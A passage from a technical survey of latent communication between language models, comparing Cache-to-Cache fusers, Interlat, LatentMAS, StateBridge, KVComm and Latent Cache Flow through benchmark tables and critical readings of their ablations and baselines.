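| Receiver with its text | 41.03 | 44.00 | 49.48 | 35.88 | 42.60 |
| Receiver with its cache | 42.92 | 52.60 | 54.52 | 41.77 | 47.95 |
| Llama3.2-1B alone | 32.30 | 32.60 | 33.57 | 31.31 | 32.45 |
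| Receiver with its text | 43.32 | 41.20 | 50.00 | 35.27 | 42.45 |
| Receiver with its cache | 44.42 | 47.80 | 53.39 | 40.77 | 46.60 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base alone | 1.03 | 2.20 | 1.48 | 5.65 | 2.59 |
| Receiver with its text | 43.87 | 46.40 | 53.91 | 38.92 | 45.78 |
| Receiver with its cache | 43.95 | 53.20 | 55.39 | 42.79 | 48.83 |

C2C scored higher than text communication in all twelve comparisons, by 0.08 to 8.6 points. On average, it raised the receiver's accuracy by 11.0 points with the Qwen2.5 sender, 9.6 with Llama and 11.9 with Qwen3-4B-Base.

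In the current abstract, Fu and colleagues report accuracy gains of 6.4–14.2% over individual models and 3.1–5.4% over text, both in percentage points, with an average speed-up of 2.5 times. The first version gave 8.5–10.5%, 3.0–5.0% and 2.0 times, and their project page still shows these older figures. The current 6.4 and 14.2 match C2C's gains over the *sender* alone, for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama3.2-1B. The gains over the receiver alone range more narrowly, from 9.6 to 11.9 points.

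In the timed exchange between Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, the whole process took 1,596 milliseconds with text, most of it spent writing the message, and 445 milliseconds with C2C. Fusing the caches took 90 milliseconds.

Averaged over the four tests, the speed-up was 3.46 times with the Qwen2.5 sender, 1.51 times with Llama and 14.41 times with Qwen3-4B-Base. The last figure is high mainly because Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model not trained to follow instructions, often wrote at length when prompted for a short message. It has little to do with the fuser. On MMLU-Redux, the text exchange took 7.54 seconds with Qwen3-4B-Base and 1.52 seconds with Qwen2.5-0.5B. A tighter limit on message length would have removed much of the difference. The headline figure of 2.5 is about the mean of 3.46 and 1.51, so it appears to exclude the base model.

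Qwen3-4B-Base scores only 1% to 6% on its own, far below chance, for the same reason. C2C avoids the problem because the sender only has to process the input. Fu and colleagues see C2C as a way for a receiver that follows instructions to draw on a stronger base model that does not.

### A copy of the receiver gives most of the gain

To find out where the improvement comes from, Fu and colleagues compared the Qwen2.5 fuser with two alternatives. In one, they trained the receiver itself on the same data, without a sender. In the other, they trained a fuser with a second copy of Qwen3-0.6B as the sender.

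| Trained part | Trained parameters | MMLU-Redux | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | C-Eval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (receiver alone) | 0 | 35.53 | 39.20 | 41.04 | 32.04 | 36.95 |
| The receiver | 596M | 36.81 | 45.80 | 47.65 | 35.81 | 41.52 |
| Fuser, copy of receiver as sender | 529M | 42.17 | 50.60 | 52.52 | 40.34 | 46.41 |
| Fuser, Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender | 478M | 42.92 | 52.60 | 54.52 | 41.77 | 47.95 |

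Average accuracy rose by 9.5 points when the sender was a copy of the receiver, and by 11.0 points when it was Qwen2.5-0.5B. The copy computes the same cache as the receiver from the same prompt, so it adds no knowledge. About 86% of the 11.0-point gain therefore didn't require a different model. It came from the fuser, which has hundreds of millions of parameters, was trained on half a million examples, and can process the prompt further before the receiver answers.

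Fu and colleagues interpret the table differently. They argue that the gain can't come only from added capacity or from fitting the training data, because the Qwen2.5 fuser scored highest on every test with the fewest trained parameters. They attribute the rest of the gain to "complementary contextual understanding" from the other model. They also note that the copy did better than ordinary training of the receiver, and suggest that a model can benefit from a second pass over its own cache.

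The table shows that training on the data is not the whole explanation, but the evidence for complementary knowledge is only the remaining 1.5 points. On OpenBookQA, the advantage over the copy is ten of 500 questions. On MMLU-Redux it is 0.75 points, and the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 fuser changed by more than that during training, from 44.30% after 300 steps to 42.92% at the end. The advantage appears on all four tests, which is some evidence that it is real, but confirming it would require repeated training runs because all the experiments used a single random seed.

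The receiver's scores with other senders don't follow the senders' own abilities either. In further experiments, Fu and colleagues trained fusers on 15,000 MMLU questions and tested them on MMLU-Redux. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a programming model, scored 25.09% alone, about as much as guessing, and raised the receiver to 46.89%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 39.86% alone and raised the receiver to 46.13%. The programming model's score may understate its ability if it often failed to answer in the required format. Even so, one would expect a sender at chance level to produce a large gain if the fuser itself caused most of the improvement.

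A poor answer format could also explain the receiver's low score without a fuser. Rossi and colleagues avoided this problem when testing the released Qwen2.5 fuser by comparing the probabilities the receiver gave to the answer options. With the fuser, accuracy rose from 34.91% to 42.54% on MMLU-Redux, from 39.91% to 54.00% on ARC-Challenge and from 39.20% to 50.80% on OpenBookQA. These results are close to the original ones, so the improvement is reproducible and comes mostly from the receiver choosing the correct answer more often.

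These results don't settle whether the receiver uses the sender's cache, because that requires a control with a mismatched cache. *Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released fuser kept its whole gain on MMLU-Redux when the sender's cache came from an unrelated question. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) reports no detectable transfer of question-specific content in its own C2C experiments.

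### Replacing the cache fails, adding to it works

Another ablation removed parts of the fuser for the same two models. In the simplest version, the fuser converts the sender's cache and replaces the receiver's cache with the result. The second version uses both caches and adds the result to the receiver's cache. The full version also has gates.

| Version | MMLU-Redux | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | C-Eval | Average |
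|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the receiver's cache | 20.01 | 21.80 | 19.57 | 21.41 | 20.70 |
| Combine both and add | 43.36 | 47.60 | 51.65 | 36.91 | 44.88 |
| Combine, add and gate | 42.92 | 52.60 | 54.52 | 41.77 | 47.95 |

Replacing the receiver's cache left its accuracy below chance. *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) cites this result in support of augmentation, where the receiver keeps its own cache and the sender's states are added to it. The result also casts doubt on what the t-SNE plot seemed to show, since a network can move one model's cache into the region occupied by another model's cache without making it usable.

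The result applies only to this conversion. Substitution can work between some models, as it did for Heo and colleagues from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B. The increase from 20.70% to 44.88% also reflects two changes, because the second version both gives the fuser the receiver's cache as input and preserves that cache in the output. Preserving the cache may explain most of the increase. The receiver scores 36.95% with no fuser, so a fuser that adds nothing useful would already bring the score back to that level.

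The gates add 3.07 points on average, and their contribution is harder to explain. Fu and colleagues found that with OpenHermes training, more than 98.21% of the gates were open on average. A receiver with 28 layers has 56 gates, 28 for keys and 28 for values, so on average less than one gate per fuser was closed. The full version therefore does nearly the same computation as the version without gates. Gating may have helped during training, when the gates take intermediate and noisy values, or the gain may come from chance variation between the two training runs.

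These fusers control the sender's influence mainly through the weights for each KV group. In some layers, the average weight for keys is below 0.1. Training on MMLU questions instead leaves only 52.67% of the gates open, and most of the open layers have average weights above 0.4. A fuser trained for one kind of task apparently relies on fewer layers and changes them more.

### Effective rank

Fu and colleagues also looked for evidence of transferred knowledge in the fused cache itself. They measured its *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of vectors varies. If the singular values of the cache matrix (the amounts of variation along its main directions) are $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ and each one's share of the total is $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

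$$\operatorname{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one is three times the other, the effective rank is about 1.75, because the vectors vary mostly in one direction.

With Qwen3-4B as sender and Qwen3-0.6B as receiver, the average effective rank of the receiver's cache rose after fusion from 388 to 395 for keys and from 532 to 560 for values. The sender's averages were 539 for keys and 689 for values. Fu and colleagues conclude that the fuser injected the sender's knowledge and enriched what the cache represents.

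The effective rank measurement doesn't support such a specific conclusion. Effective rank measures how varied the vectors are, regardless of what the variation means, and adding random noise to a cache would usually raise it too. A fuser that computed its changes from the receiver's cache alone could also raise it. Comparing this fuser with one trained on a copy of the receiver would be more informative.

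### The text message could not include the answer

C2C's advantage over text depends on what the sender writes. In the text baseline, the sender is instructed to write one clear sentence of essential background knowledge without solving the question or giving the answer. The sender's template has a field for the question but not for the answer options, which have their own field in the receiver's prompt.

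Fu and colleagues illustrate the effect of this instruction with a question about Hill, who does not want to ask why environmental destruction might be immoral. The models must choose what Hill asks instead, and the right option is why people who do such damage might be bad people. Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote a sentence about sustainability, biodiversity and human impact on nature, which is background knowledge, as requested, but doesn't help complete Hill's question. After reading it, Qwen3-0.6B chose an option about the benefits of preserving the environment. With C2C it chose correctly, although each model alone had chosen the same wrong option.

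C2C doesn't restrict the sender in this way. The sender reads the question with all its options, and its cache may already encode which one it would choose. A fuser that passed on only the letter of that option would convey two bits, but if the sender were much stronger than the receiver, those two bits would be more useful than most sentences of background. Passing on the letter can't explain the whole gain with the small senders, because the receiver with C2C scored higher than those senders did.

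The comparison is also uneven because the fuser was trained on 500,000 examples, while neither model in the text baseline received further training. Training the receiver alone raised its average to 41.52%, close to the 42.60% it reached without training when given a message from Qwen2.5-0.5B. A fairer baseline would let the sender include its answer in the message, and train the receiver on the same examples with these messages added.

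The short multiple-choice answers also limit the conclusions, but Fu and colleagues did test other tasks. On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, they trained the fuser on three-quarters of the data and tested it on the rest, so C2C again had training on the tasks that text communication lacked. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender, C2C beat text by 3.9 points on inputs of up to 4,000 tokens and by 5.1 points on inputs above 8,000. With Qwen3-4B as sender, whose messages were presumably better, C2C averaged 37.97 and text 36.18.

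A small experiment on GSM8K suggests that text and C2C can complement each other. Qwen3-0.6B solved 41.17% of these maths problems alone, 61.18% when an earlier step wrote an interpretation of the problem, and 62.55% when C2C replaced the written interpretation. With both, it solved 78.01%.

### Stronger and weaker senders

Better evidence that C2C can transfer something comes from tests in which the sender is much larger than the receiver. Fu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver. They also tried a more elaborate fuser, C2C-C, which first passes the sender's cache through a three-layer network. Accuracy is again in per cent.

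| | MMLU-Redux | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge | C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B alone | 35.53 | 39.20 | 41.04 | 32.04 |
| With text from Qwen3-4B | 42.95 | 46.40 | 52.00 | 36.96 |
| With C2C | 45.92 | 55.20 | 60.17 | 44.40 |
| With C2C-C | 62.78 | 70.40 | 80.96 | 60.63 |
| Qwen3-4B alone | 71.38 | 79.40 | 87.48 | 68.09 |

C2C-C closed 76% to 86% of the gap between the two models. Training the receiver directly had added only 1.3 points on MMLU-Redux, so the fuser's 27-point gain there probably depended at least partly on the sender. Sender size also seems to matter in another experiment, where a fuser from Qwen3-4B-Base raised Qwen3-0.6B to 60.71% on MMLU-Redux, compared with 46.13% for one from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Using both fusers together, without further training, gave 64.60%. A version of C2C-C with a copy of the receiver as sender would show how much of its gain depends on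 the larger model.

For these questions, however, there is little reason to use the receiver. Qwen3-4B alone was more accurate than either combination on every test. It answered MMLU-Redux questions in 0.24 seconds, faster than C2C (0.27 seconds) but slower than C2C-C (0.15 seconds). Pairing a large reader with a small writer could save more when answers are long, because the small model uses less computation per token, but answers in this experiment were at most eight tokens long.

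Fu and colleagues also varied the sizes of the senders, from the Qwen2.5 series, and the receivers, from the Qwen3 series. As senders got larger, the gains from C2C generally grew faster than those from text. The C2C gains were smaller for larger receivers, which the researchers attribute to those receivers' higher starting scores and to their knowledge overlapping more with the senders'. They have released fusers for receivers of up to eight billion parameters, but the main results and the ablations use Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver.

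Accuracy can fall when the sender is much weaker than the receiver, whether the models communicate through C2C or text. Fu and colleagues illustrate this with an accounting question about a firm that has made $5,600 of credit sales, collected $1,900 of it and owes $1,200 in salaries. The month's income is $2,500 higher if the firm counts income when earned and costs when incurred, rather than when cash changes hands. On its own, Qwen3-0.6B chose $2,500, though its arithmetic led to $2,400. With C2C from Qwen2.5-0.5B, it subtracted the collections from the sales, left out the salaries and chose $3,700.

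The researchers say that the sender misled the receiver. The sender, Qwen2.5-0.5B, did choose $3,700 on its own, but it had calculated $3,100 by a different route. The receiver may have adopted the sender's choice, or the fuser may have disturbed the receiver's calculation, which happened to end at the same option.

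## From October 2025: hidden-state messages and cache relays between agents

C2C needs a separate fuser for every pair of models, and both models must read the same prompt. In late 2025 and 2026, other researchers built simpler channels for *agents*, language models that each have a role in a larger task, such as planning or checking. Interlat and StateBridge send hidden states, which the receiver treats as token embeddings at its input layer. LatentMAS and KVComm relay KV caches. Most of these channels connect copies of one model or closely related models, and only the Interlat experiments include a pair from different families.

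### Interlat: a plan sent as hidden states

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Interlat, in which the sender writes a plan for a task. Instead of the plan's tokens, the receiver gets the last-layer hidden state from which the sender chose each token. An adapter, made of a self-attention layer and a projection, processes these hidden states before the receiver uses them.

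The sender is usually the instruction-tuned version of a model and the receiver starts as the base version, so the two are related but have different weights. Du and colleagues train the receiver along with the adapter, using three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda_S \mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} + \lambda_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}.$$

The task loss rewards correct responses. The separation loss rewards the receiver for responding differently to the right message $H$ than to a message $\tilde H$ from another task:

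$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S} \mathrm{JS}\big(p(\cdot\mid C_t, H),\ p(\cdot\mid C_t,\tilde H)\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of positions in the correct response, $C_t$ is the text before position $t$, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence JS measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The receiver could satisfy this loss by producing odd tokens whenever it gets a message. The alignment loss prevents that by keeping the receiver's predictions close to those made from the written plan.

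During training, Du and colleagues also replace a random share of each message, starting from its beginning, with the embeddings of the written plan. The success rate on one set of tests fell from 70.5% to 33.1% without this step, and to 4.1% without the adapter.

Most tests use ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which the receiver has 20 steps to finish each task. The "seen" tasks take place in environments that appeared in the training data, and the "unseen" tasks in new ones. The table gives success rates as percentages, with seen tasks first.

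| Receiver's training and message | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat, correct message | 70.5 / 65.4 | 61.2 / 57.5 | 70.7 / 70.9 |
| Trained on written plans, written plan | 67.1 / 64.9 | 57.9 / 50.8 | 69.4 / 70.8 |
| Trained without plans, no message | 65.7 / 62.7 | 57.1 / 50.3 | 67.2 / 70.3 |
| Interlat, no message | 62.1 / 62.2 | 50.5 / 44.0 | 63.6 / 58.4 |
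| Interlat, message from another task | 61.4 / 61.9 | 53.6 / 47.0 | 65.0 / 63.4 |
| Interlat, noise with the message's mean and covariance | 65.7 / 64.9 | 44.5 / 34.3 | 60.7 / 64.9 |
| Interlat, noise with its covariance only | 60.0 / 61.9 | 13.8 / 13.2 | 57.9 / 66.4 |

Giving the receiver a message from another task lowered success on seen tasks by 6 to 9 points, so the receiver responds to what the message contains. But the separation loss trained it to react to mismatched messages, so the drop overstates how much a correct message helps. On seen tasks, Interlat scored 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than a receiver trained without plans. On unseen tasks, the gain was 7.2 points with the smallest model, 2.7 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6 with LLaMA.

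The noise tests suggest the receivers use different parts of the message. For Qwen2.5-7B on unseen tasks, noise with the message's mean and covariance did almost as well as the message. This noise still contains information, because the average of a plan's hidden states may indicate what the plan is about. With that average removed, success fell to the same level as with no message. The smaller Qwen model did much worse with either kind of noise, which fits Du and colleagues' view that the receiver depends on the finer structure of the message.

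On unseen tasks, the LLaMA receiver scored higher when the message was replaced with noise that matched only its covariance (66.4%) than when there was no message (58.4%). The receiver was trained with messages, so it probably performs badly without them, which makes the no-message condition a weak baseline.

In the cross-family test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sent messages to LLaMA3.1-8B. The receiver succeeded on 71.0% of seen tasks and 71.4% of unseen tasks, within half a percentage point of its results with a LLaMA sender. The models' different tokenizers did not matter because the message arrives as a sequence of extra vectors, so positions don't have to match between the models. Du and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of understanding across model families, but they report no test with mismatched messages for this pair, and LLaMA succeeded on 70.3% of unseen tasks without any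 plan.

Interlat helped less on MATH, a set of competition problems. The receiver solved 36.9%, compared with 38.4% for one trained on written plans and 36.3% for one trained without plans.

### Eight vectors in place of a plan

A full Interlat message has about 440 vectors and takes 9.2 seconds to generate. To shorten it, Du and colleagues freeze the receiver and train a second sender that never writes text. At each step, this sender feeds its last hidden state back to itself through a small projection, and the resulting vectors form the message. The training rewards messages that lead the receiver to the correct response. It also rewards short messages that produce the same predictions in the receiver as the full message, especially where the full message made those predictions more certain. Finally, it keeps the average direction of the short message close to that of the full one.

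With eight vectors, the trained sender took 0.20 seconds. The receiver then succeeded on 66.4% of seen tasks, about halfway between its results with no message and with the full message. On unseen tasks it succeeded on 60.5%, slightly less than with no message. The paper's headline speed-up of 24 times comes from a sender without compression training, which took 0.39 seconds for eight vectors. With that sender, the receiver succeeded on 64.0% of seen tasks and 57.5% of unseen tasks.

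### LatentMAS: copies that pass on their caches

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) avoids training by giving every role to a copy of the same model. In its sequential arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn, and only the solver writes text.

The planner reads the question and its instructions, then feeds its last-layer hidden state back to itself as the next input. It repeats this up to 80 times. Hidden states do not resemble the embeddings that the model normally takes as input, so LatentMAS first multiplies each hidden state $h$ by a matrix computed from the model's own weights:

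$$e = hW_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger} W_{\text{in}}.$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ contains the token embeddings, and $W_{\text{out}}$ turns hidden states into token scores. The symbol $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. On three tests, this conversion raised accuracy by 2.3% to 5.3%.

Zou and colleagues call the fed-back vectors latent thoughts. The planner's cache holds entries for its prompt and these thoughts, and the critic prepends them all to its own cache at each layer. The critic and then the refiner pass on their caches in the same way.

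Zou and colleagues call this transfer lossless on the basis of a theorem that an agent receiving the cache produces the same output as one that takes in the previous agent's output directly. This is because earlier tokens influence later ones only through their keys and values. The theorem holds only if the agents have the same weights, the cache entries keep their positions, and the agent without the cache takes in the sender's whole sequence, including both prompt and thoughts. It does not compare the cache with a written message.

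A second theorem does make that comparison. Expressing $m$ latent thoughts of $d$ numbers each in text, without loss, would take on the order of $dm/\log V$ tokens, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. The proof assumes the linear representation hypothesis, roughly that a model represents concepts as directions in its hidden states. Like Liu's bit count, the result describes how much information the vectors could hold, and a useful plan may need far less.

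In the sequential arrangement, Zou and colleagues report an average gain of 2.8% over agents that exchange text, with answers four times as fast and 71% fewer output tokens. Across their 24 comparisons with Qwen3 models, the gain averages about 1.5 percentage points, or 2.3% in relative terms. They also tested two Llama models, which may explain why the reported average is higher. Individual results range from a loss of 1.6 points on GSM8K to a gain of 5.4 points on HumanEval+, a programming test. The gains of about three points on AIME, a mathematics competition, represent one more problem solved out of 30. The gains are most consistent on MBPP+, another programming test, where they range from 2.9 to 5.1 points across all three model sizes.

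The speedup occurs because three of the four agents take at most 80 steps each, while their counterparts write hundreds or thousands of tokens.

### StateBridge: rotating hidden states onto token embeddings

*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the four roles but lets each agent write its message. The agent then passes on the last-layer hidden states of the final 64 tokens, converted so that the next agent can use them as embeddings. All agents in a run are copies of one model, so the paper's results "across models" come from four models, each working only with copies of itself.

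The conversion starts from two sets of vectors for the same 64 tokens, the hidden states $S$ and the ordinary embeddings $R$. StateBridge subtracts each set's mean, $\mu_S$ or $\mu_R$, and whitens the result, which means rescaling it so that no direction varies more than another:

$$S_w = (S - \mathbf{1}\mu_S^\top)\,\Sigma_S^{-1/2}, \qquad R_w = (R - \mathbf{1}\mu_R^\top)\,\Sigma_R^{-1/2}.$$

$\Sigma_S$ and $\Sigma_R$ are the covariance matrices of the two sets, with a small constant $\lambda = 0.001$ added along the diagonal. StateBridge then looks for the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings the first set closest to the second. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution:

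$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert S_w Q - R_w \rVert_F^2 = UV^\top, \qquad \text{where } S_w^\top R_w = UDV^\top$$

is a singular value decomposition. Finally, the method restores the scale and mean of the embeddings:

$$\tilde S = S_w Q^* \Sigma_R^{1/2} + \mathbf{1}\mu_R^\top.$$

Next, StateBridge rescales each vector to the average length of a token embedding, because hidden states in Qwen3-4B are about 140 times as long. It then moves each vector 30% of the way towards the nearest embedding in the vocabulary.

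Peng and colleagues choose a rotation because it preserves the distances between the sender's whitened states, and they think these distances hold information that the tokens lack. But whitening has already removed most of that information. When there are fewer vectors than dimensions, as with 64 vectors of 2,560 numbers, whitening puts every pair almost equally far apart, however far apart they were before.

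For example, suppose two tokens have hidden states $(10,0)$ and $(0,10)$ and embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$. After centring and whitening, the hidden states become $(0.71,-0.71)$ and $(-0.71,0.71)$, and the embeddings become $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$. A rotation maps the whitened hidden states exactly onto the whitened embeddings, and restoring the scale and mean gives the original embeddings, $(1,0)$ and $(3,0)$. Any other two distinct hidden states would have given the same result.

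The same holds for 64 tokens as $\lambda$ approaches zero, provided that no hidden state is a combination of the others. Because $\lambda$ is only 0.001 and the hidden states are so large, the equations produce little more than the embeddings of the last 64 tokens, which amount to a short piece of text.

Peng and colleagues prove that ridge regression, an alternative they reject, also returns the token embeddings when its penalty is small. But in their test with Qwen3-4B, ridge regression averaged 74.9% and StateBridge 82.4%. The scores should have been close if both methods had returned nearly the same vectors, so the ridge penalty may have been large, or the software may differ from the published equations. Prepending the plain embeddings of the same 64 tokens would settle this, but the paper doesn't include that control. Its test with random noise in place of the message shows only that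 noise is harmful, since the average fell to 48.8%, well below the 71.6% of a single agent.

Peng and colleagues give a medical example as evidence that the vectors hold more information than the tokens. From a message whose last 16 tokens end in "Plummer-Vinson", the critic reconstructed much of the plan, including the word "koilonychia", which the tokens did not contain. But koilonychia, or spoon-shaped nails, is a known sign of Plummer-Vinson syndrome, so the critic could have produced the word from what it learned in training.

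The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Single agent | Text | LatentMAS | StateBridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (5 tests) | 71.6 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B (8 tests) | 62.6 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B (8 tests) | 76.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 | 81.0 |
| OLMo3-7B-Think (5 tests) | 71.8 | 73.9 | 55.1 | 76.7 |

StateBridge had the best or joint-best score in 22 of 26 comparisons. For Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, however, all 39 scores for the other methods exactly match those of Zou and colleagues, so Peng and colleagues probably copied them instead of repeating the runs. On MedQA, a medical exam, StateBridge's agents could write up to 8,192 tokens, while Zou and colleagues give a limit of 4,096. The higher limit may explain some of StateBridge's gains of 3 to 4 points on that test.

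The most striking number is LatentMAS's 55.1% with OLMo3. Peng and colleagues suggest that cache transfer breaks when the layer structure differs between models, but the sender and receiver here were copies with identical layers. The cause is more likely another part of LatentMAS, such as feeding hidden states back as input, or how the software handles OLMo3.

### KVComm: choosing which layers to send

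In LatentMAS and StateBridge, every agent reads the question. *KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) studies different-context transfer, in which the sender reads a document and the receiver reads only a question about it. It tests four models, each paired with a copy of itself, and five pairs of models fine-tuned from the same base.

The KVComm paper first tested placing the sender's hidden states for all the document's tokens in front of the receiver's own. This worked only when the states came from the sender's early layers and entered the receiver's early layers, which saves little computation because the receiver still has to process the document in most of its layers. The KVComm method instead sends keys and values from only some layers. In those layers, the receiver places the sender's entries in front of its own, and in the others it processes only the question's tokens.

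To choose the layers, KVComm measures how much attention the question pays to the document. If $a^l_{h,q,c}$ is the attention weight from question token $q$ to document token $c$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, the average over $H$ heads and $|Q|$ question tokens is

$$\hat S_a^l = \frac{1}{H|Q|}\sum_{h}\sum_{q}\sum_{c} a^l_{h,q,c}.$$

KVComm rescales these averages so that the lowest layer gets 0 and the highest gets 1, which gives $S_a^l$. It then adds a preference for layers near the middle of the model, where Shi and colleagues expect the most transferable content:

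$$S^l = \alpha S_a^l + (1-\alpha)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(l-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The centre $\mu$ is half the number of layers, and $\sigma$ is 10. For Qwen and Falcon models, $\alpha$ is 0.8, so a layer ten layers from the middle with a rescaled attention of 0.6 scores $0.8\times0.6 + 0.2\times0.61 = 0.60$. For Llama models, $\alpha$ is 1, so a layer's distance from the middle doesn't affect its score. KVComm keeps the highest-scoring layers and needs only one example to choose them for a given pair of models and task.

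The table gives HotpotQA results as F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer. In the written-summary condition, the sender summarises the document without knowing the question.

| Sender and receiver | No message | Written summary | 30% of layers | 50% | 70% | Receiver reads the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, copies | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
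| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned pair | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, copies | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned pair | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Falcon3-7B, copies | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Falcon3-7B, fine-tuned pair | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

KVComm clearly conveys the document's content, since the receiver has no other access to it. Shi and colleagues say that sending 30% of the layers can be enough to match a receiver that reads the document. On HotpotQA, that share never came close to matching it, and with the Qwen models the receiver did worse than with no message. Sending half the layers beat the written summary for all six pairs, but the summary is a weak baseline because it was written without the question and may leave out the fact the receiver needs. Sending the document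 as text gave the best result for five of the six pairs, but Shi and colleagues report that KVComm takes 2.5 to 6 times less computation.

KVCOMM, spelled in capitals, is a different system by Ye and colleagues, also published in October 2025. It speeds up copies of one model that read the same passage after different introductions. The introduction changes the passage's cache entries, so one copy cannot reuse another's entries unchanged. According to Shi and colleagues, KVCOMM keeps a pool of examples, called anchors, that record how entries changed after earlier introductions, and uses them to adjust the stored cache. The receiver already has access to the passage, so KVCOMM saves computation without giving the receiver new information.

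### What each channel sends and requires

The sizes below assume that every method used Qwen3-4B, with its 5 kilobytes per hidden state and 147 kilobytes per cached token.

| | One message | Size | Training | Models tested together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat | A vector for each of about 440 plan tokens | 2.3 MB | Adapter and receiver | Instruction-tuned and base versions; Qwen2.5 with LLaMA3.1 |
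| StateBridge | 64 converted vectors | 0.3 MB | None | Copies |
| LatentMAS | Cache of a 200-token prompt and 40 thoughts | 35 MB | None | Copies |
| KVComm | Half the layers of a 200-token document's cache | 15 MB | None; one example to choose layers | Copies; fine-tuned versions of one base |

Interlat tolerates the most differences between models, because its message enters only at the input layer and the receiver learns to interpret that message. StateBridge also enters at the input layer, but it looks up the sender's tokens in the receiver's embedding table, so as published it needs a shared tokenizer and vectors of equal length. LatentMAS and KVComm need matching layers, KV groups and coordinates, because the receiver uses the sender's keys and values unchanged.

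### Why copies are the easy case

A relay between copies of the same model needs no translation. If KVComm sent every layer and kept the document's positions, the receiving copy would answer as if it had read the document itself. The last column of the HotpotQA table therefore also shows the result that a complete relay between copies would achieve, which a bridge from a different model has to approximate.

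Even fine-tuning can make the relay less effective. With 70% of the layers, the Qwen copies scored slightly higher than the receiver that read the document, while the fine-tuned Qwen pair reached 77% of that receiver's score. For Falcon the share fell from 77% to 72%, and for Llama-3.2-3B it barely changed. A bridge between separately trained models has to handle much larger differences than those between the fine-tuned pairs.

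Copies also provide a baseline for claims about shared knowledge, as they did for C2C. When both agents read the same question, a different sender shows that knowledge was transferred only if it helps more than a copy of the receiver given the same number of steps. Experiments with copies still need mismatched-cache controls, because a receiver may ignore even a cache in its own format, and better translation would not fix that. Researchers therefore audited LatentMAS and KVComm in July and August 2026, while others studied how to detect tampering with relayed caches.

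## From May 2026: bridges for models that have read different texts

KVComm can pass a receiving model information from a document that model has not read, but it works only between copies of one model or closely related models. Cache-to-Cache (C2C) works across model families, but it pairs the two caches token by token, so both models must read the same prompt. Agents that share a task usually divide the reading. One might read who directed a film and another where that director was born. Neither alone can say where the film's director was born, and C2C cannot pair their caches because the passages do not match token by token.

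Chen and colleagues tried C2C between Qwen3 models when only the sender saw the question. The sender's prompt averaged 117 tokens and the receiver's 14. The receiver solved at most 3% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

Four systems from May to September 2026 let models share caches even when they have read different texts. Latent Cache Flow and XKV condense the sender's cache into a summary and use it to adjust the receiver's cache. Dense alignment translates the whole cache. CacheBack uses the receiver's question to decide what to send, but it connects only copies of the same model. All four aim to give the receiver information it lacks, whereas *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) translates caches mainly to avoid the computation needed for the receiver to read a text.

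### Latent Cache Flow: one narrow channel for keys and values

Rossi and colleagues presented Latent Cache Flow (LCF) at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They began by shrinking C2C's fuser, which uses separate networks for keys and values although a layer computes both from the same hidden state. LCF uses one network for both. For each token and layer, it joins the keys and values of both models into one vector $x$. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as sender and Qwen3-0.6B as receiver, $x$ has 2,304 numbers. LCF compresses them to a vector $z$ of 128 numbers, and turns one half of $z$ into a change to the receiver's keys and the other half into a change to its values:

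$$z = \mathrm{MLP}(W_{\text{down}}\,x), \qquad [z_K, z_V] = z, \qquad \Delta_K = W^K_{\text{up}} z_K, \qquad \Delta_V = W^V_{\text{up}} z_V.$$

Here MLP is a small two-layer network. LCF then weights, gates and adds the changes as C2C does. The fuser has 19.4 million weights, compared with 478 million for C2C.

After training, the gates for six of the receiver's 28 layers were closed, and three more layers lowered accuracy. The researchers kept the nine most important of the rest, which left 6.2 million weights, or 13 megabytes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

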